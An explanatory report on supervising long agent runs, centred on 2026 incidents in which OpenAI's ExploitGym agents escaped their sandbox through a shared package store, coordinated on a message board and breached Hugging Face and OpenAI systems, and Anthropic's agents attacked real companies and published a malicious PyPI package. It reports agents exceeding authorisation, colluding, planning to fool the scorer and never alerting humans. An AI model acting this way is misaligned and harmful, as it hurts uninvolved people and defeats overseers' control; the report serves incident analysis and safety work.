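# How AI developers supervise and contain long agent runs in testing and training

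## What an unsupervised agent run is

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that takes many steps towards a goal without a human turn between them. AI developers, and the government bodies that test their models, set agents to work on tasks in large numbers. Each attempt by one agent at one task, from start to stop, is a run. Many runs end within minutes, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that act on their own for hours, days or even weeks. A run that no person watches as it happens is an unsupervised run. (The phrase has nothing to do with "unsupervised learning", which is a way of training on unlabelled data.)

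Developers use such runs mainly to measure what a model can do, which they call evaluation, and to train it to do more.

### One task from prompt to score

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can repair a small program that calculates due dates for library books. The program gets the date wrong for loans that cross the end of February in a leap year. The tester writes a prompt telling the model that some due dates are wrong and asking it to find and fix the fault.

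A model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness (some testers say "scaffold"), which is the software that gives it tools, instructions and limits. For example, a prompt might ask for a fix to a program that gets loan dates wrong. The harness sends the model the prompt and a description of its only tool, a command line, and sets a two-hour limit. The model first writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, and concludes that the fault is probably in the code that counts days. It then writes a command to open that file. The harness runs the command and returns the file's contents to the model, which reasons again and writes another command. The agent tests a loan from 20 February, gets a wrong date, edits a line, finds that the edit breaks ordinary years, and edits again. After forty such steps, with no human input since the prompt, it reports that it has finished.

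All these commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting other systems. If the agent deletes every file it can find, the tester loses one copy of a library program and opens a new sandbox. Most sandboxes have some openings, because many tasks need something from outside, such as a standard software package for handling dates. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 security incident describes how its research environment handled this. Each run had its own container, a walled-off compartment with its own files and tools, and separate controls determined what could pass between the container and the network. Some tasks had no internet access by design. In others, the agent could browse in a limited way or fetch packages from a store inside the company instead of the public internet.

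When the agent stops or its two hours run out, a scoring program runs the repaired code on 200 loans that the agent never saw. It gives a 1 if every due date is right and a 0 if any is wrong. The tester also keeps the transcript, which records the model's reasoning, its actions and their results. The score alone can mislead, because if the agent had found the list of correct dates in the sandbox and copied it into the program, it would still have scored 1, and only a reader of the transcript would know. Getting a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

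A single run proves little, because the same model can fail a task on one run and pass it on the next. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, starts six independent runs on each task, or about 1,000 runs per model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

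### Evaluation runs and training runs

In an evaluation, the tester records the score for the library task without changing the model, whereas in reinforcement learning (RL) the developer uses the score to train it. The task, its tools and its automatic scoring then make up a training environment. The developer has the model attempt the task many times, then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the behaviour in the high-scoring runs becomes more likely. RL works best where software can check the answer, which is why it has driven gains in coding and mathematics in particular, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

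Training reinforces whatever scores well. If eight of 64 attempts at the library task pass, six because the agent repaired the code and two because it copied the answers, training reinforces the copying along with the repairing unless a person or a piece of software catches those two and marks them down. Undetected copying in an evaluation spoils one measurement, but in training it can become a habit that the model carries into later tasks. A model can therefore learn misbehaviour that no person ever saw. OpenAI's report describes a suggestive case, in which agents that found a new way to pass messages to one another in July 2026 came from a model that the company had trained while an earlier unintended channel was open. The timing does not prove that training taught them to look for such channels.

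### Cyber evaluations

Developers use the same setup to test hacking skill, usually with capture-the-flag tasks, a format from security contests. The tester puts a secret string of characters, the flag, where an agent can read it only by breaking in. Submitting the right string therefore shows that the agent broke in, and a program can check the string instantly without human judgement.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of this kind, with 898 tasks based on flaws found in real software. Of these, 520 concern ordinary programs, 193 the Linux kernel, and 185 V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers. The academic members of the team designed the test, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provided feedback and access to models.

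In each task, the agent receives the program's source code, a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers the flaw. The input might only crash the program, and the agent has to turn it into an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to gain access or control. The target machine holds a freshly generated flag outside the agent's scope, which is the set of systems and actions that the task permits. Reading the flag requires running code with privileges that the agent should not be able to get.

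To pass, an agent must capture the flag using the flaw it was given. A second agent acts as judge and checks this afterwards by reading the whole transcript. The two strongest models in May 2026 often captured flags without using the given flaw. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, of which 157 counted as successes, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 120 counted. In most of the captures that didn't count, the agent had found a more useful flaw near the given one and switched to it. More rarely, it concluded that the given flaw would not get it to the flag and looked for an entirely new way in. The judging seems sound, because on 58 transcripts labelled by human experts, one judge agreed with them every time and the other 56 times.

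These scores come from runs with a two-hour limit and the target's standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, Claude Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120. OpenAI released a newer model in September 2026, and its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100% on a different test, ExploitBench.

### What "reduced safeguards" removes

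The version of GPT-5.5 that ordinary customers use would score zero on ExploitGym. When Wang and colleagues tested it with OpenAI's default safety filters on, the filters blocked every attempt, 88.2% of them before the agent had used any tools. Such a result measures the filters rather than the model's abilities. To measure those abilities, testers run the model with reduced safeguards, meaning without some or all of the filters and refusals in the released version.

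Developers remove more of a model's protections for some runs than for others. A released model usually has at least two kinds. It has been trained to refuse certain requests, and separate software, often called a classifier, checks its inputs and outputs and blocks those that look dangerous. For ExploitGym, OpenAI and Anthropic switched off the classifiers under programmes for approved security researchers. The trained refusals remained, and because of these GPT-5.4 declined to continue in 36 cases. OpenAI's internal tests in July 2026 left out more. OpenAI says the models ran without its deployed cyber safeguards, its products' system prompts (standing instructions) or its automatic review systems.

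OpenAI tests this way because it has to know a model's full ability before it can design safeguards to match. That is a fair reason, but with the filters gone, the only barriers left are any refusals the model still makes, the sandbox, and the person or system monitoring the run.

### Three kinds of supervision

The simplest form of supervision is a person who watches the run live and can stop it. This is hardly practical for large tests. Claude Mythos Preview spent on average 102 minutes on an ExploitGym task, and the harness called the model about 289 times. One pass through all 898 tasks would take about 1,500 hours, or about 38 working weeks for one person watching full time. Testers also run many agents at the same time. METR's roughly 1,000 runs would take only about a day if nothing broke.

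A monitor, which is software and often another AI model, can do some of the watching instead. It reads a run and flags or blocks actions while the agent is still working. The monitor that OpenAI described in July 2026 reads the entire run so far, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something the user would not have approved. It can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether the agent may continue. Other monitors only raise an alarm, so the run continues unless someone stops it. In June 2026 a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity from an evaluation. The staff on call investigated and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

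Another form of supervision is reviewing transcripts after the run has ended. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual reading to look for signs of reward hacking in its transcripts, and several people check the suspicious ones before the scores become final. The two ExploitGym judges also review runs, and a human decided the 19 of 313 successful runs on which they disagreed. Review can correct a score and, if it happens before the training step, keep a developer from rewarding a bad run, but it cannot undo an action that has already reached someone else's computer.

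An unsupervised run may have both an automated monitor and a later transcript review, or neither. If the tester starts the library task on a Friday evening and goes home, the run is unsupervised because no person is watching. But a monitor could still check every command and pause the agent if it tries to contact an address outside the sandbox, and a colleague could read the transcript on Monday. Without the monitor, an agent that got out of the sandbox at nine on Friday evening could keep acting all weekend before anyone noticed. If nobody reads the transcript either, the tester may never find out, because the score will look the same.

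### How long the runs have become

The time an agent spends working is easy to confuse with the time a human expert would need for the same task. METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of progress, uses human time. METR times skilled professionals on most of the tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a human. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours for a two-hour task.

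Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Less than a year later, Cotra (2026) gave figures of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for its successor, Opus 4.6, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By then the test had too few hard tasks to measure the horizon precisely. METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the plausible range for Opus 4.6 still ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

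METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The figure holds for well-defined tasks with checkable answers. Everyday work is messier, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal use to argue that the tasks models can finish in such work are many times shorter.

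Agents are also given more time to work than before, partly because stronger models make better use of it. Wang and colleagues gave two models six hours per ExploitGym task instead of two. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 15 tasks, nearly all within the first half hour. Claude Mythos Preview was still solving more tasks well after the second hour and had not clearly levelled off by the sixth. Testers who stop such a model early will underrate it, so they have a reason to allow longer runs. In 2026, agents on such runs at OpenAI and several other organisations got out of their test environments and into real systems.

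## How OpenAI's agents left a sealed test and reached Hugging Face

The best-documented of these break-ins happened in July 2026. OpenAI's agents were taking the ExploitGym hacking test in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They found an indirect way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. The trouble had begun two months earlier, in training runs on tasks unrelated to hacking, and OpenAI's staff noticed parts of it three times before the break-in.

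### Notes in a shared store

The agents got out through OpenAI's internal store of software packages, which ran on a product called Artifactory. The agents could connect to the store, and the store could connect to the internet to download packages. Many runs that should have been isolated from one another used the same store and login.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the events began on 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible, but the agent had no internet access. After a long search for another route, the agent tried to make the store fetch the files. The attempt failed, but the agent wrote a file to the store in the process. On 12 May another agent, which was missing a file for a different task, guessed that an agent elsewhere might have a copy. It left a note in the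 store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. The shared login let the agents write to the store, so they did not have to break into anything to do this.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to send requests through it to the internet, partly by drawing on information from the message board. On the same day, in an unrelated batch of work, other agents found six Hugging Face access tokens (strings that work like passwords) that users had left exposed online. They used the tokens to access those users' accounts, create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for web traffic. This happened seven weeks before Hugging Face announced an intrusion. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity contributed to the July break-in.

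Around 26 May an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI's August accounts do not name the team or anyone it told. Agents were still using the store in the same way in June.

### An alert, an outage and a restart

In June, OpenAI began training the model that would later drive most of the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start to 11 June, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI trained the model to be highly persistent and to work well with other agents, and never intended to release it. During training, the model could use what earlier agents had left in the store.

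On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym evaluation used another flaw to make themselves administrators of the store. The next day a security tool detected a scan of OpenAI's internal network. The on-call staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and linked it to agents that were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The staff had found most of the problem two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, but they advised that the run could go on. OpenAI gives no reason for the decision to continue. Perhaps the staff saw nothing odd in a network scan during a hacking test.

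The agents ran their own commands on the store for another week and shared what they learned, until their traffic brought the store down late on 4 July. Monitoring systems raised an alert on 5 July. This time the responders found an administrator account that no employee had created and other signs that agents had taken control. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the store without the shared login, and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

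The staff found the flaw, closed it and told the vendor within two days, which was a decent response by the ordinary standards of software security. But they had repaired only the software, and the agents that had broken it were about to get access to it again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders handling the outage did not know the message board existed.

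### Into Hugging Face

At the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, many with enough budget to run for days. The safety classifiers were off, and the monitors that read models' reasoning in many of OpenAI's other runs did not cover these evaluations. The remaining safeguards were the sandbox, the controls on network traffic and the company's general security tools.

The earliest runs that outside investigators later examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and a few minutes after midnight agents were out of the sandbox and on the public internet, again through the store. OpenAI had blocked the route to administrator rights that agents had used in June, but the same product had other weaknesses. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) found that the release notes of a later version credited OpenAI with discovering eight flaws, although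 OpenAI's models identified some of these during the review after the incident.

By the evening of 8 July the agents also had a new message board. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that works on AI safety, later examined about 1,300 transcripts and the board's contents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the main board to one agent, which had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Three hours after that message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the persistent research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

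The agents soon began to organise, claiming jobs, setting up mailboxes, and posting words such as HOLD and VETO to keep others from overwriting their work. One agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own runs, because the results could help the others. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably have missed, however long it ran. The group was also clumsy at times. Agents mistook one another's identities, ignored requests to pause, and in one case allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan.

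On 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, which gave them a base on the open internet. The next day, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to return internal files, including credentials for the production systems that run the live service. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on one of the production servers. Within 13 hours, agents had gone on to gain administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of linked servers).

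Hundreds of agents had dropped other projects to join the attack. METR counted 533 that were already established on the board when it began, and over 90% of them took part. In total, about 700 agents participated.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process killed the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it cannot have stopped the agents to halt it. The remaining agents kept collecting credentials and data until Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

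Hugging Face had caught the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort through security signals. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. 11 and 12 July were a Saturday and Sunday, so the weekend may have slowed its response.

### The extent of the break-in

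The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and gained full control of at least one of the underlying machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, parts of which they copied into public repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, databases, internal network and messaging system. One agent opened a draft change to the company's private code, but the change never went into use. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

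Besides the application on Modal, the agents used publicly exposed credentials to enter four customer accounts on four other companies' services. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read data from the other two.

Published figures for the size and length of the attack differ, mostly because they measure different things. On 16 July Hugging Face reported more than 17,000 recorded events. Its later reconstruction, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these from logs that the agents had left on an outside sandbox, so the full number is probably higher. It estimates that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its own infrastructure. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, this is shorter than the period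 the logs cover because the agents entered production only on 11 July. METR's figure of 70,000 counts messages between the agents, including some unrelated to Hugging Face.

### How OpenAI learned that it was the attacker

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that autonomous agents were responsible but not which model they ran on or who had launched them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

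OpenAI's agents were still running at this point and had turned back to the company's internal network. They had regained administrator rights over the store on 13 July. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected with the store. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later.

Agents did much of their damage inside OpenAI during those hours. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and had found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store. The agents also created openings that potentially exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. At 17:34, three minutes before the responders began to stop the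 runs, one agent captured the flag for an assigned task. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face credentials found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's store. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. That day it blocked all new ExploitGym runs and cut the sandboxes off from the store, and on 21 July it told the public about the incident.

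The 20 July halt covered ExploitGym, but other work with the same research models continued. OpenAI reported shutting down the whole model family by 23 July, but then found one more version in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

### What the agents were after

In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said that they had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR and Redwood's findings suggest a different motive, because the agents could already produce the right answer to any task. They had worked out how the test generates its flags within hours of setting up the board. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected its judge to reject any flag captured without using the given flaw. So they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to get a cheat past it, and they hoped to find clues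 in records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's internal version of ExploitGym had no such judge, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag. The attack on Hugging Face did not raise the agents' scores.

METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60% mainly aimed to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30% to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. These percentages are rough because an AI model classified the reasoning, METR had little time to check the results, and an agent might want another agent's transcript for either purpose. The ranking of the two aims seems more reliable, since agents that already have the answers have little reason to steal them. Many agents also worked on ways to deceive the scorer about how they had obtained their flags, but METR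 saw no general method succeed in the period it studied.

Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That fits METR's evidence, but the agents often recognised that they had no permission. One reasoned: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it took that as authorisation. Agents could be scrupulous about smaller things. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system.

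METR searched all the transcripts and found three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent did. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to do it. OpenAI could not have relied on the agents to report one another, no matter how many of them saw that the activity was wrong.

METR's account of the agents' reasoning is less reliable than its message counts, which come directly from the contents of the board. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but they caught errors and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

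### The missed chances to stop

OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on 26 August. In the technical report, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter account it wrote "should have". "Should have" is right for 27 June, because the staff on call had worked out at the time that agents in a supposedly isolated test were exchanging messages and using a shared service to get at other parts of the network.

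Stopping that one run would probably not have been enough, because the next batch of agents would have had the same store, the same kind of tasks and, in many cases, the same model. The restart of 7 July was the better opportunity. OpenAI had already paused a number of evaluations and taken the store offline, so waiting longer would mainly have delayed some research. If the people in charge had put together what the team saw in May, what the on-call staff found in June and what the outage revealed in July, they would have had good reason to keep the store away from the agents altogether, as OpenAI did on 20 July.

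OpenAI's partial explanation is that agents can behave in ways that fit neither of its usual categories, security incidents and safety incidents, so the people who see a warning may not be the ones who understand it. This seems plausible for the outage, which looked at first like a damaged server. It is less convincing for May and June, when staff had seen the messages between agents. OpenAI has since started to rewrite its rules on who must be told about such behavior and who can stop a run.

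Better monitoring might have helped. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so the system would be expected to detect it. The larger problem is that an alert only helps if somebody acts on it, and the run continued after the tools raised an alert on 27 June.

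OpenAI had another chance to discover its agents' role after the break-in. Hugging Face's post of 16 July described a swarm of agents working from short-lived sandboxes, apparently with software made for security research. On 5 July, OpenAI had found that agents from its own hacking test had taken over one of its servers. Yet it responded to the post by asking whether it was among the victims, rather than searching its current transcripts for Hugging Face's name. That search would probably have shown on 17 July whether its agents were responsible, two days before agents took control of the research cluster.

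At first, outside critics focused on how OpenAI described what happened. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security specialist Marcus Hutchins called the disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". His criticism has some merit. In its post of 21 July, OpenAI stressed how capable the models were, credited its security team with discovering the activity, and invited defenders to apply for access to the same models. It did not mention the outage or the earlier alert. OpenAI had connected the two incidents only the day before and may not yet have known about May, but it did know it had rebuilt the store two weeks earlier.

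Executives at other AI companies also pressed for details. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions on 23 July because the investigation was still under way. Two days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also asked OpenAI for computing resources worth $100 million to help build cyber defences.

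OpenAI's August report met much of the demand for detail. It describes the attack and the warnings of May, June and early July, often timing events to the minute. But the only explanation of why staff let the runs continue still comes from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI, and the agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the safeguards and OpenAI's handling of the incident. At the end of August OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had responded to the early signals.

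## Tests connected to the internet by mistake or by design

OpenAI's agents had to use a flaw in a package store to reach the internet. In several other tests in 2026, agents already had internet access. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the access was a mistake, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, allowed it deliberately. In both places, agents attacked people or companies that had nothing to do with the test.

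### Four incidents at Anthropic

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during capture-the-flag tasks in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. Each prompt described a fictional scenario and told the agent it had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew the machines were online. The models ran without the classifiers that protect released versions, but they kept their safety training. The incidents involved seven runs, each with a single agent that worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

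The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. It recognised that it could no longer reach the target and tried to end the run with the command for doing so, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile it looked for other ways to continue, found a route to the internet and got into an unrelated third party's machine. There it gained administrator access and read one person's private information. The run ended when the agent's budget ran out.

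Four of the seven runs used Claude Opus 4.7, whose task was to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the most aggressive of these runs, the agent attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name. It noted in its reasoning that the website and its users were real, but still assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site from the test network. It downloaded user records, deleted an account and collected chat histories. The fact that the system was real did not make the agent stop in any of the four runs.

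Claude Mythos 5 found the open connection after about 30 actions. By action 70 it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public store from which programmers install most Python software, and it expected the fictional company's staff to install it. Opening an account took most of the run, and at one point the agent looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that scan new packages for malware. One vendor's scanner exposed its own credentials, and the agent used them to enter that vendor's live database. The agent was preparing another package when the session timed out.

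Early in the run, the agent had considered that the internet might be real, and had written that publishing the package would then be "NOT okay". It dismissed the worry for poor reasons. It did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the systems' 2026 date as a sign that they were staged. When the scanners began to install its package, it decided that they were scripted actors in the exercise.

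The remaining run used an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The environment automatically shut down the agent's target machine after 24 hours, and the agent went looking for the target on the open internet. It ran many tests to check whether this internet was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the internet. It then assumed the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants, tried to get into several and succeeded with one. Hundreds of actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped, without any human prompting.

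In July, Anthropic found the contrast between this run and the others encouraging, because the newest of the three models it had then examined was the one that stopped. Its later tests make the contrast look much weaker. When researchers restarted the run from the moment the agent had recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. A long run may offer many such moments, so an agent with a small chance of stopping at each one could still be likely to stop eventually. But if the agent tends to make the same choice every time, it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which possibility is closer to the truth.

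### How Anthropic found the runs

Nobody noticed these attacks while they were happening. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. It searched 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access and had identified three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations. The two it reached had not detected anything. The earliest attack happened in April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts for about three months.

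The search also missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including the transcripts of the January incident. Anthropic found the set in August while assembling material for an independent review by METR. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including reinforcement learning runs and evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those.

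The second search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, which does not rule out less serious ones. Finding the known incidents is some evidence that the search works, but four is a small number to test it on, and the reviewer was a model from the same family as the agents under review.

### From "operational failure" to "recklessness"

Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mostly on the test environment. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where alignment means how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. The agents had received a false statement about their situation, so treating real systems as part of the exercise was arguably reasonable.

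On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew much of this defence. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and for recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The July account had relied on what the agents wrote about their surroundings, and Anthropic conceded that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements.

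Researchers found some of the evidence for biased reasoning by giving each result that Mythos 5 had received during the run, without any context, to a separate copy of the model. These copies judged 79% of the results to be probable signs of a real system, while the agent had clearly said so about only 1% during the run. The comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies had not read a prompt saying that there was no internet access. Such a prompt gives an agent a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation, but not to favor that explanation so strongly, especially once it is looking for cryptocurrency to finish a hacking exercise.

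The agent also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems as the run went on. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked it about this possibility. Shortly after it committed to the PyPI plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when it published the package, even though it had collected more evidence by then that the internet was real. The agent admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described its answer as a private note that no operator would read, and in 13% when they did not.

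The best evidence comes from resampling, in which researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, edit what the agent has seen, and let the model continue from there many times. If the agent attacked PyPI because it thought PyPI was simulated, evidence that PyPI was real should have made it stop. When researchers added such evidence near the point where the agent had committed to the plan, the share of continuations in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It took actions outside the sandbox about 45% of the time with or without that evidence.

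When the latest result included a line stating that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued with the original upload, though in 22% of continuations it searched for a simulated way to do the same thing. Reminders of the task's scope also worked, but their effect faded quickly. A message telling the agent to leave other systems alone stopped it 90% of the time if it was the last thing the agent had read, but only 40% of the time if the agent had taken three turns since reading it. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which an agent continues mainly because it has already been doing so. Such momentum would have a lot of time to build up in a run of nearly 1,900 actions.

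Opus 4.7, by contrast, had already identified the company as real, so further proof made almost no difference. It attacked or read data from the real site in about 69% of unedited continuations and in 67% of those where a registration record showed that the business was years old. But a notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, nearly all of it reading, and a prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. A sentence in the prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented this incident.

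In the other two incidents, the agents had no working way to end their runs. When the research model was told that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The Opus 4.6 agent had tried to quit eight times. July's explanation still fits these two incidents fairly well, because a working exit would probably have ended the runs before any attack, but it does not fit the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. That is surely right, but a sealed environment would only have hidden Mythos 5's recklessness.

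In these experiments, each continuation starts with everything the agent did before the cut, so some of the misbehaviour may be copied from the transcript. AI models classified most of the answers, and no person could check them all. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity for signs that Mythos 5 doubted its own statements. It found weak signs of doubt, but the tools can produce false explanations, and the company considers the results inconclusive.

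### What the simulated replications found

Anthropic built simulations of the incidents and ran them from the start to find out how newer models would behave. An AI model simulated the environment, inventing the websites, packages and people that the agent met, and tried to draw out bad behaviour. The hacking scenario could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Researchers counted the runs in which an agent took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Another scenario used ordinary coding and data tasks that an agent could complete only by testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

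| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking scenario | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5. In the hacking scenario, though, they did no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, two older models that had attacked real systems. The improvement looks more like a return to normal after one unusually bad model than steady progress. Anthropic now attributes Mythos 5's poor results partly to its decision to leave out some alignment training. The sandbox results are more encouraging, because the rate of misbehaviour has fallen in most of the newer models. None of the released models repeated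 a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face.

A simulation cannot show what these models would do to a target they knew to be real. In every run where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it had written that at least part of its surroundings was fake. In 76% of those runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted the infrastructure as real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also acted harmfully only after concluding that they were in a simulation. This time the models were correct and harmed nobody, but an agent on the real internet can reach the same conclusion through nearly identical reasoning and harm real people.

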